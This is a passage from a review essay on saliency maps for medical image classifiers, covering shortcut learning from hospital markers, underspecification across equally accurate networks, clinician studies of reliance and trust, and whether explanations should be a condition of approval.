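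DenseNet-121 networks trained on either dataset had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset. DeGrave and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70 when they tested the networks on the other dataset, a loss of roughly half their advantage over guessing. Performance also dropped for two simpler models. Janizek says in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that a new architecture had a limited impact, while better data had a large one.

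Saliency maps helped identify possible shortcuts. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left–right markers, arrows, the corners of the image and the shoulders. The researchers then trained another network to make negative radiographs look positive and vice versa. It changed the lungs, but also the markers and the borders of the image.

Neither result shows how much a marker affects the diagnosis, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative radiograph. They measured the output in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of COVID-19. For the negative radiograph, the log odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising the probability from about one in a million to 50%. For the positive radiograph, the log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, but the probability stayed above 98%. The marker therefore had a large effect, but other evidence kept the prediction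 positive.

As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive radiograph's log odds as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the negative radiograph's log odds as much. These figures are for one pair of images, so they do not show how often a marker would change a diagnosis.

### Equal scores at one hospital, different results elsewhere

Every network trained on the COVID-19 data could score better by learning the shortcut. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied a different problem, in which the training data do not determine which of many equally accurate networks a developer gets. They retrained networks with new random seeds and gave them stress tests, which measure performance under conditions that the ordinary test set does not cover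 well.

Networks with nearly equal accuracy on everyday photographs can differ much more on altered versions of them. The accuracies of 50 ResNet-50s had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ImageNet, but 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the altered ones.

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten diabetic retinopathy networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks' AUCs varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the small sample did not easily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). The predicted probabilities of two networks matched actual disease rates about equally well for the four familiar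 camera types, but not for the new one.

The evidence for skin conditions is weaker. Accuracy on skin type IV, a medium-brown skin tone, varied more among ten networks than random grouping of the images would explain (p = 0.03). Types II, III and V did not show this effect. With four groups, there is an 11% chance that at least one p-value would be this low by luck. D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory. In both medical cases they compared only the networks' outputs, so it is unknown whether the networks with the most unusual saliency maps also performed worst.

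Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on NIH radiographs and compared their maps and outputs on radiographs from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. The table shows the AUC, averaged over findings, and the share of Grad-CAM maps whose highest point fell inside the area radiologists had marked.

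| Test site | AUC, DenseNet-121 | AUC, transformer | Highest point in marked area, DenseNet-121 | Highest point in marked area, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.847 | 0.837 | 49% | 19% |
| Stanford | 0.824 | 0.803 | 54% | 37% |
| Hanoi | 0.893 | 0.886 | 33% | 22% |

The networks had nearly equal AUCs at every site, although their maps localised disease very differently. Rejecting the transformer because of its NIH maps would have raised AUC by about 0.02 at Stanford and by less than 0.01 in Hanoi. Part of the difference in localisation may come from Grad-CAM, which Chapagai and colleagues consider a weak method for the transformer.

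A model can also fail seriously at a new hospital while its AUC stays stable. With the threshold chosen at the NIH, the DenseNet-121 detected 42% of oedema cases there but fewer than 1% at Stanford, where the transformer detected none. The DenseNet-121's AUC for oedema at Stanford was still above 0.82, so it ranked patients well and the threshold was the main problem.

Chapagai and colleagues then tested whether maps could identify false positives. They measured how concentrated each map was on the chest and used this score to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. For the DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM maps, the score had an AUC of 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The distance between the network's output and the threshold gave a higher AUC at all three sites (0.61 to 0.69).

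Adding the map score to a confidence-based error detector fitted at the NIH made the detector worse in Hanoi. With confidence accounted for, wrong predictions at the NIH had maps slightly more concentrated on the chest than correct predictions did, but the reverse was true in Hanoi. This weakens Poudel and Veksler's suggestion that highlights outside the lungs are a sign of error. However, fewer than 3% of the DenseNet-121's positive predictions had maps less concentrated on the chest than a uniform map, so the study provides little evidence about maps that mostly highlight the border.

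### Planted shortcuts

When a shortcut occurs naturally in the data, nobody knows exactly what a faithful map should highlight. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, avoided this problem by adding their own shortcuts to the training images. They added a hospital tag, "MGH", to the hand radiographs of children before puberty and trained a network to sort the radiographs by bone age. They trained other networks on images with stripes or a blurred background.

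To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added it to untagged images that the network had assigned to other age groups. They counted the network as relying on the tag if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the pre-puberty group. They used networks that did so for fewer than 10% of the images as normal controls.

Saliency maps were fairly good at confirming a shortcut that the examiner already suspected. On tagged hand radiographs, maps from the network that relied on the tag had an SSIM of 0.65 to 0.81 with an ideal map that marks only the tag. But maps from the normal network also resembled the ideal map (0.46 to 0.61). In a dog-breed task, the normal network's gradient maps matched the ideal map better than the shortcut network's did (0.76 against 0.71). A map can therefore highlight a marker that the network doesn't rely on. *Feature salience* (2026), which tested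 watermarks and image lightness, similarly concludes that maps highlight features because the features stand out, not because they help with the task.

Unknown shortcuts are harder to find because the examiner may not have any images that contain them. On untagged radiographs, maps from the normal network and the one that relied on the tag had an SSIM of 0.35 to 0.39 for three saliency methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues describe an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the maps did differ for three of the methods, but they conclude that the maps would not alert an examiner. Without a retraining baseline, we can't tell whether two normal networks would have differed just as much. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

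*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests when saliency maps might reveal a shortcut. Every training photograph of a car had a small white square in the top left corner, and the photographs of cats did not. The network was 98.0% accurate with the marker present but 63.0% accurate without it. Even on unmarked photographs, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map was in the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for plain gradients. This may be because, with only two classes, a missing marker counts as evidence for a cat. An examiner who knew nothing about the marker could notice that the maps kept highlighting the same corner.

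This is less likely to work if the shortcut is rare or appears in different places. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) addresses this by dividing each image into segments and tabulating the average saliency of each. Doing this across many images revealed a shortcut that had little effect on accuracy.

Some shortcuts have no specific location in the image. Adebayo and colleagues found that none of the saliency methods they tested reliably revealed the background blur. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* instead tests the dataset, using networks that respond only to one suspected shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate patients with COVID-19 from those without it, the shortcut is available to any network trained on the data. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx,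 a public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled.

A network can also use a patient's sex or race as a shortcut, even if people can't see either in the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work by the same research group that compared saliency maps for Alzheimer's disease with maps for sex and race. Similar maps suggest a shared shortcut, but a disease and a patient's sex can also affect the same part of the brain in different ways.

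Maps may not lead people to reject a flawed network even when a shortcut is visible. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a network that identifies dog breeds. For a network with a planted shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. Warning participants about possible shortcuts did not lower the SmoothGrad rating further.

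### Covering what one network highlights

A direct test requires access to both networks but no retraining. Suppose that a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 highlight different regions:

1. For each patient, select a region that only the ResNet-50's map highlights and another of the same size that only the DenseNet-121's map highlights.
2. Replace each region in turn with realistic content, such as the surrounding tissue or the same region from another radiograph.
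3. Run both networks on the original and altered images. Record the change in log odds for each patient and the AUC for the whole group.
4. Do the same with several regions of the same size and shape elsewhere, and subtract the average change.

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) uses a similar control in mammography. It measures the effect of filling in a lesion from the surrounding tissue, then subtracts the average effect of filling in up to five regions elsewhere in the breast the same way. This removes the general effect of editing an image.

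If each network's output changes more when its highlighted region is removed than when the other network's is, the maps reflect a real difference between the networks. If both outputs change equally, the networks depend on the same evidence even though their maps differ. An output that does not change is ambiguous, as in the example with two signs.

To test whether a network relies on a marker in one corner of the images, a researcher can cover that corner in every image. Suppose a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 both have an AUC of 0.90, but only the DenseNet-121's saliency maps highlight the corner. The ResNet-50's output depends on a lung sign that occurs in 90% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones. The DenseNet-121's output is the sum of a less reliable lung sign and the marker, each of which occurs in 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones. Within each group, the sign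 and the marker occur independently of each other.

| Test images | AUC, ResNet-50 | AUC, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Original hospital, corner covered | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| New hospital, marker on half of all radiographs regardless of disease | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| New hospital, marker linked to disease as before | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Covering the corner leaves the DenseNet-121 with only its lung sign to use. Its AUC is even lower than this at a hospital where the marker is unrelated to disease, because the marker adds noise to the output. If the marker is also linked to disease at the new hospital, external validation shows no difference between the networks, but covering the corner still reveals one.

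The AUC alone can miss an effect of covering the corner. If the network's output fell by the same amount for every patient, their ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but some outputs could fall below the threshold for a positive diagnosis.

### Transplanting a marker and retraining without it

Covering a marker tests only patients whose radiographs contain one. A researcher can test whether the marker could cause false alarms by pasting it into radiographs of healthy patients and counting how many the network then classifies as positive. Pasting in random patches of the same size controls for the effect of editing the image. With 1,000 patches, as in the COVID-19 study, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001.

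Some features, such as a catheter that crosses the chest, are too complex to cut and paste. *RoentMod* (2025) uses a generative model to add or remove features in chest radiographs. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) uses generated images to find features, such as catheters, that accompany a diagnosis in the training data. Three radiologists checked real radiographs for these features. A generative model may also change other parts of the image, so researchers should check for unintended changes.

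Retraining instead measures how well an architecture can do without the shortcut. The researcher covers the marker in all the training images, or selects patients so that the marker is equally common in diseased and healthy ones, and then trains each architecture several times. Zech and colleagues took the second approach in their experiment with equal pneumonia rates. Covering the marker is riskier when other parts of the image contain the same information. If most of a radiograph reveals the hospital, a network trained without the corner token can learn another sign of the hospital.

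### Testing by hospital, scanner and patient group

External validation should report the AUC separately for each hospital, because a network can raise its pooled AUC by recognising where a scan came from. It should also report sensitivity and specificity at the threshold doctors will use. Both networks need to be tested on the same patients, including enough with the disease to estimate the AUC precisely. With 39 pneumonia cases in Indiana, the 95% confidence interval for the jointly trained network's AUC ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

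The same problem can arise within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable radiographs taken in the emergency department from those taken on inpatient wards with 100% accuracy. The pneumonia rates in the two groups were 32.8% and 41.1%, respectively. Zech and colleagues discovered only after looking through the images that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that one set of images was stored with black and white reversed. Separate results for each scanner and department would show how well a network performs when it cannot gain from such differences.

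When a shortcut is common at every hospital, the researcher needs to choose patients by whether the shortcut is present. Chest drains accompany treated pneumothoraces everywhere, so adding hospitals may not reveal that a network has learned to detect the drain, but comparing the two networks on patients without a drain would.

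## Studies of clinicians who are shown saliency maps

Two networks that give every patient the same prediction can lead to different diagnoses, because a clinician may accept the prediction when shown one saliency map and reject it when shown another. Researchers have measured three outcomes of showing maps to clinicians, and a map can raise one while lowering another. Accuracy is how often the clinician's final diagnosis is right. Reliance is how often that diagnosis matches the network's prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. Stated trust is the trust clinicians report on a rating scale.

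### Accuracy with and without maps

To isolate the effect of a map, a study has to compare clinicians who see a prediction and a map with clinicians who see only the prediction. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, did this with 113 US radiologists, who each checked 50 chest radiographs for lung lesions. All of them saw the network's score for each radiograph, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% without heatmaps and 83.8% with them.

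Both groups detected 90.4% of the radiographs with lesions, so the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. The figures imply that specificity rose from 67.8% to 77.2%. The network alone had a balanced accuracy of 82.2%, higher than that of the radiologists without heatmaps. But it missed 29% of the radiographs with lesions, compared with 10% for the radiologists.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial in *JAMA* that tested explanations of systematically biased models. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest radiograph, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Their accuracy was 73.0% on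 two cases without a model. They then saw three cases with a standard model's predictions and three with a biased model's. About half, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations.

| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

When the model was biased, explanations improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This result is compatible with explanations recovering more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased model, or with them making the loss worse. Clinicians who saw the explanations were still clearly less accurate than they had been without any model. Sarah Jabbour, the trial's first author, says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

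Other studies found that maps helped clinicians little beyond the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one of the most rigorous, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a network's prediction and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad map as well. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed after seeing the explanations were wrong. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received COVID-19 predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses.

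*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much larger benefit. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, and when they saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about 25%. However, they always read the images without heatmaps first, so a second look and memory of the first could explain part of both changes. The heatmaps may also have revealed the network's prediction, and the study had no condition in which the radiologists saw the prediction without a heatmap.

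Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, also showed every image without a heatmap first, but found a harmful effect. The 94 participants (40 radiographers and 54 students) each viewed three of 21 X-ray examinations of the arm, hand or fingers. They saw the plain images, then a heatmap, then the network's diagnosis with its confidence. On examinations with a fracture or other abnormality, their accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap and rose to 72.4% after the diagnosis. Because the heatmap came before the diagnosis, participants may have had to guess whether a highlighted region meant disease. The network also performed poorly, diagnosing 12 of the 21 examinations correctly, the same number as if it had called them all normal.

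A map is more likely to help if it highlights a sign that the clinician can recognise. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports a study in which clinicians identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. On a photograph of a person with Noonan syndrome, clinicians who saw a saliency map improved more than those who saw only the prediction. The map highlighted the eyes, whose downward slant is a classic sign of the syndrome. The researchers picked this photograph because the two groups differed so much on it, so it is not typical.

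### Reliance on right and wrong predictions

In Senoner and colleagues' trial, heatmaps made radiologists follow the network more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

| Radiologists' response | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a correct prediction | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Followed a wrong prediction | 42.3% | 49.2% |

The difference between the two rows shows how well radiologists told correct predictions from wrong ones. It was 30.1 points without heatmaps and 32.9 with them, so most of what the heatmaps did was to increase reliance in general. (The second row rests on fewer decisions, so it is less certain.)

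More reliance can still improve accuracy if the network is usually right. Suppose that a network answers a yes-or-no question correctly for a fraction a of patients. If a clinician follows correct predictions with probability F and wrong ones with probability W, the clinician's accuracy is

aF + (1 − a)(1 − W)

Heatmaps raised F by 9.7 points and W by 6.9. Changes of this size improve clinicians' accuracy whenever the network's accuracy, a, is above 6.9/(9.7 + 6.9), or 42%. Almost any network in use should exceed this overall, but it might fall below it for a group of patients it is biased against.

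In a second experiment by Senoner and colleagues, heatmaps helped Siemens factory workers reject wrong predictions when inspecting images of electronic products for defects. The workers overruled 86.4% of wrong predictions without heatmaps and 96.9% with them. They also had a picture of a faultless product, which may have made it easy to check a highlighted part. A possible lung lesion is harder to verify from a radiograph alone.

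Physicians can also rely more on a prediction without noticing. A 2024 randomised experiment in *Radiology* compared two types of explanation for diagnostic advice on chest radiographs, with 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. One group saw local explanations, which boxed the important regions of the radiograph, and the other saw global explanations, which compared the radiograph with a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. Each participant read eight cases, six with correct advice and two with incorrect.

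| Advice | Physicians' accuracy, local explanations | Physicians' accuracy, global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Local explanations improved accuracy when the advice was correct. When the advice was incorrect, the difference between the groups was small and could be due to chance. Every case appeared with correct advice for some physicians and incorrect advice for others, so harder cases do not explain the large drop in accuracy between the two rows.

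The researchers also found that physicians brought their diagnosis into line with the advice faster when it came with local explanations, even if the advice was incorrect. They interpret this speed as reliance without verification. The type of explanation had no significant effect on the physicians' confidence or on how useful they found the advice, so a questionnaire about confidence and usefulness would not have revealed the difference.

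This experiment does not show how real saliency maps would affect clinicians. Radiologists prepared the advice and drew the boxes, which were probably better placed than many Grad-CAM maps. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so the boxes may have increased reliance on the advice or the example images may have reduced it.

Ud Din and colleagues describe two further studies that give little reason to expect maps to protect against wrong advice. In one, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and heatmaps did not reduce their reliance on incorrect suggestions. In the other, eye tracking showed that physicians gave explanations no more attention when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

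### Stated trust

Most studies of clinicians' self-reported trust conclude that explanations increase it. The table gives Ud Din and colleagues' count of studies that measured each outcome directly. The count covers all types of explanation, although most of the 51 studies used heatmaps or similar methods.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
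| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both positive safety results came from designs that had clinicians compare cases or arguments instead of viewing a heatmap. The evidence is weak overall, since the median study had ten clinicians and the review rates about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias.

Clinicians have also criticized saliency maps. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, showed seven radiologists five maps from a network that detects distal myopathy, a group of muscle disorders, on MRI scans. The radiologists complained that the maps were too broad and highlighted areas outside the relevant muscles. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. Five said they distrusted the network, and the other two tended to distrust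 it.

Seven people are too few to estimate how common such distrust is. The 95% confidence interval for five out of seven is 29% to 96%. Most of the seven were residents or clinical researchers, and no comparison group rated the model without seeing its maps. The study did not test whether the maps changed anyone's diagnosis.

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, saliency maps had the lowest average satisfaction score of the explanations tested. One surgeon objected that a map shows which part of the image the system is using but not the level of confidence in its prediction.

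Trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. In Rainey and colleagues' study, average trust on a scale from 0 to 5 fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. Some participants left before the final rating, which may have affected the averages. The participants were right to trust the network less, given its poor record, but its feedback still lowered their accuracy by 4.8 points on examinations where it was wrong.

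### Trust and warranted trust

Trust in a prediction is warranted if the clinician has good reason to think it is right. A map helps only if it makes clinicians trust correct predictions more than wrong ones. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of explanations for chest radiographs, distinguishes the correctness of the prediction from that of the explanation, and three radiologists judged both.

| Explanation | Prediction wrong | Prediction right |
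|---|---|---|
| Less correct | Revealing | Confusing |
| More correct | Misleading | Convincing |

Revealing and convincing explanations help a clinician make the right decision. A misleading explanation can persuade a clinician to accept a wrong prediction, for example by highlighting a plausible patch of lung in a patient without pneumonia. A confusing explanation can make a clinician reject a correct prediction.

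Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, show maps that could be confusing in this way. Their network diagnoses breast ultrasound images with the help of radiologists' standard terms for a lesion, such as the type of margin, and they compared it with a version that did not use these terms. In their examples, the version without the terms predicted correctly, but its maps highlighted irrelevant structures.

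Clinicians can have good reason to distrust a saliency map without having reason to distrust the network. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues tested the myopathy network's maps by blurring the highest-scoring parts of each image first, then repeating the test starting with the lowest-scoring parts. On average, the order made almost no difference to the network's output. The maps therefore did not identify what the network relied on, and the radiologists had good reason to distrust them. But this is little evidence against the network's predictions, which were 94.8% accurate in cross-validation.

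Suppose that a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 always make the same prediction and are correct for 90% of patients. The ResNet-50's maps highlight the lungs, and clinicians follow 90% of its predictions. The DenseNet-121's maps highlight a shoulder, and clinicians follow 70%. If these rates are the same for right and wrong predictions, the formula above gives clinicians an accuracy of 82% with the ResNet-50 and 66% with the DenseNet-121. Clinicians would do better with the ResNet-50 even though its maps don't help them tell which predictions are wrong. They would also accept 90% of its errors, compared with 70% of the DenseNet-121's. Telling them that both networks are 90% accurate might increase their reliance just as much.

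The DenseNet-121 could be the better choice if its maps highlighted the shoulder mainly when it was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues' results give little reason to expect this, because how strongly a map concentrated on the chest did not reliably distinguish correct predictions from false positives.

### Two explanations that conflict

A clinician may see explanations from two networks that support different diagnoses. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) studied this kind of conflict outside medicine. They asked 178 people online to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine. Everyone saw the same 20 reviews with the predictions of a linear classifier, which was wrong about eight of them. One group also saw the words that LIME identified as supporting each prediction. Another group saw these words plus a neural network's opposite prediction and the words that supported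 it.

People who saw the second model's explanation followed fewer of the wrong predictions and reported less trust in the predictions, but their accuracy did not change significantly. If it had stayed exactly the same, they would have rejected one more correct prediction for every additional wrong prediction they rejected. The dissenting explanation would then have made them more sceptical but no better at recognising errors.

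The second model's explanation may not have caused the effect. Extra information alone was not enough to produce it, because people relied more on wrong predictions when they saw evidence for and against from a single model. But no group saw the second model's prediction without its explanation, so learning that another model disagreed might have had the same effect.

The two models also differed in accuracy (87% and 79%). They disagreed about only 10% of the test reviews, and the experiment used only those reviews, so their disagreement would affect far fewer decisions in ordinary use.

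An opposing explanation is also easy to produce. Reingold and colleagues retrained a neural network on one test review at a time to reverse its prediction for that review. This worked for about 80% of the reviews, and the network's overall accuracy stayed at about 88%. An accurate model with the opposite prediction is therefore weak evidence against the original prediction if someone trained it to give that result. Two independently trained networks would be more informative.

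Ud Din and colleagues describe the closest medical evidence, a study of ten clinicians. The clinicians were more accurate when they were given explanations for and against a diagnosis than when they were given a single prediction, and their trust corresponded better to whether the advice was right. The study is small, and explanations for and against a diagnosis are different from two maps that support the same diagnosis. If both networks predict pneumonia but highlight different parts of the lungs, a clinician might conclude that there are two signs of disease, or that neither map is reliable.

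### A trial with two equally accurate networks

None of these studies showed clinicians the maps of two equally accurate networks. Ud Din and colleagues do not describe such a study in their review either, but they searched for comparisons with other explanation methods or with AI without explanations, not with a second network.

Abbaspour Onari and colleagues built three versions of their network that combined features in different ways and had accuracies of 93.2%, 93.4% and 94.8%. On the five scans with expert markings, 7%, 11% and 30% of the maps' total score fell inside the marked area, respectively. The radiologists saw only the maps from the third version, so the study could not compare their responses to the different maps.

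A suitable trial would use a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 with nearly equal AUC, sensitivity and specificity on patients from a new hospital. The researchers would compute both networks' maps with the same saliency method and choose patients for whom the networks make the same prediction but highlight different regions, including some for whom the prediction is wrong. Before the trial, they would cover the highlighted regions to find out which maps are faithful.

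Clinicians would first record their own diagnosis. They would then see one of the following:

1. The prediction alone.
2. The prediction and the ResNet-50's map.
3. The prediction and the DenseNet-121's map.
4. The prediction and both maps, labelled as coming from two equally accurate networks.

Comparing the second and third conditions would show whether the choice of network affects the clinician's decision. The fourth would show how clinicians respond when they know about the disagreement. A further group could see maps from two training runs of the ResNet-50 to test whether clinicians respond differently when the disagreement comes from retraining alone.

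A separate comparison is needed for patients for whom the networks make different predictions. All clinicians would see both predictions, but only half would see the maps. This would separate the effect of the maps from the effect of learning that the predictions differ, which Reingold and colleagues' experiment could not do.

The main outcomes would be the accuracy of the final diagnosis, how often clinicians follow correct predictions, and how often they follow wrong ones. The researchers would measure stated trust separately. Because the trial would include more wrong predictions than clinicians normally see in a hospital, the researchers would need to recalculate overall accuracy for a realistic error rate. Clinicians might also become more suspicious of the predictions if they notice many errors.

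The trial would have to be large. Suppose it should detect a difference like the one in Senoner and colleagues' trial, where radiologists overruled 57.7% of wrong predictions without heatmaps and 50.8% with them. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

7.84 × (0.577 × 0.423 + 0.508 × 0.492) / 0.069² ≈ 810

decisions about wrong predictions, if all decisions are independent. If each clinician makes ten such decisions and these correlate at 0.1, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, which means about 155 clinicians per condition.

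The study would need fewer clinicians if each took part in the first three conditions, with different patients in each, because the researchers could then compare each clinician's decisions across conditions. Every patient should appear equally often in each condition. The fourth condition should come last or have its own group of clinicians, because people who have seen two equally accurate networks highlight different regions may then respond differently to a single map.

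## Choosing between two equally accurate networks

A developer whose ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 have equal AUCs but different saliency maps could ignore the maps, reject the network with the worse maps, investigate the disagreement, or build a network that shows its evidence more directly. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that a network's opacity is a problem insofar as it hinders good performance on new patients or good decisions by the clinicians who use the network. We can judge each option by whether it helps with either of these.

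### Relying on validation alone

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, recommend thorough validation instead of explanations and caution against making explainability a requirement. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, also oppose requiring explainability. They point out that explaining a black-box network currently means adding a second model that produces explanations after the fact. That model can give a wrong explanation even when the network's output is correct.

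Doctors often give results more weight than explanations. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory, which trials later showed to be false, that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. A saliency map that highlights the right part of a lung could be equally persuasive and still be wrong. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports Ghassemi's finding that people see explainable AI as more trustworthy even when it is less accurate.

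In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, because a hospital can ask for both. They add that clinical trials are slow and expensive, and that participants often differ from ordinary patients. If explanations show that a model is clinically implausible, its developer can drop it before a trial.

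This reply is weaker for saliency maps than for other explanations, as Cinà and colleagues partly concede. If a map highlights a kidney, we don't know whether the network recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. Cinà and colleagues take their example of an explanation a clinician can check from patient records, where a method might single out glucose level or body mass index.

A bigger problem for the validation-only approach is that validation covers only the patients and conditions tested. If two networks tie at three hospitals, the developer can reasonably pick either, unless the networks would perform differently at a fourth. The saliency maps, which this approach leaves out, might suggest what to test next.

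### Making maps a condition of approval

Poudel and Veksler want developers to compare saliency maps with anatomical boundaries as a formal validation step. They would not consider a network clinically relevant if it failed this check, however accurate it was. Their best argument is that a benchmark can't reveal that a network relies on the wrong features if those features predict the right answer throughout the benchmark. An anatomical check is also much cheaper than a trial.

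But the check could reject good networks. One example is Asare's DINOv2-L, whose output depended on the tumour even though its Grad-CAM maps were poor. Another is Chapagai and colleagues' transformer, whose AUC nearly matched their DenseNet-121's at every hospital. Poudel and Veksler also give no pass mark, and they acknowledge using only one saliency method and data from one site.

A pass mark would create a different problem, because developers can search a Rashomon set for a model that meets a regulator's metric without meeting the principle behind it, as Ganesh and colleagues warn. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If each trained network has a 10% chance of passing an anatomical check by luck, and the results are independent, a developer who trains 20 networks has an 88% chance of finding at least one that passes.

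Elangovan and Ting would judge networks by whether their explanation stability holds up under different saliency methods. Among equally accurate architectures, they want developers and hospital purchasers to prefer the one whose stability score changes least between methods. They also propose that benchmarks penalise the variance of these scores:

σ² = (1/|A|) Σ (Sₐ − S̄)²

Here A is the set of saliency methods, Sₐ is the network's stability score under method a, and S̄ is its average score. In Elangovan and Ting's experiment, the variance was 0.00002 for DenseNet201 and 0.0045 for InceptionV3. Variance alone is a poor basis for choosing a network, because one that scored 0.2 under both methods would have zero variance and rank above InceptionV3, even though InceptionV3 scored far higher under both. They propose reporting the variance alongside the scores but don't explain how to weigh one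 against the other.

They also answer the objection that unstable explanations are harmless as long as accuracy holds. They argue that highlighting different anatomy for the same disease signals inconsistent reasoning and undermines clinicians' trust. A different map does not necessarily mean different reasoning, however, because a map can change while the output still depends on the same things. To support the claim about trust, they cite Ghassemi and colleagues and Babic and colleagues as saying that adoption requires trustworthy explanations, but both papers argue against requiring explanations.

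Another objection is that saliency methods measure different things, so we should expect them to disagree. Elangovan and Ting largely accept this and reply that it makes testing several methods more important. Their reply is a good reason not to call a network's explanations stable after testing only one method, but it isn't a reason to prefer the network on which two methods give similar scores.

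Their proposal for regulators is easier to defend. A developer who advertises explanations would have to name the saliency method in the submission and validate again after changing it. Otherwise, a regulator could assess a product with Grad-CAM maps while clinicians see LayerCAM maps that nobody has checked. This rule would make sense even if maps had no role in choosing the network.

### Investigating the disagreement

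When the maps agree poorly, a developer can instead use them to decide which image regions to cover in tests. The developer can then use those tests and external validation to find out whether the difference matters, and choose a network on that basis. This approach is compatible with much of the case for validation. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues object mainly to explanations of individual cases and accept that explanations can be useful in aggregate.

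The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* treats predictive performance, physiological plausibility, faithfulness, users' understanding and benefit to patients as separate properties. Evidence for one is therefore a reason to test the others, but it can't replace those tests.

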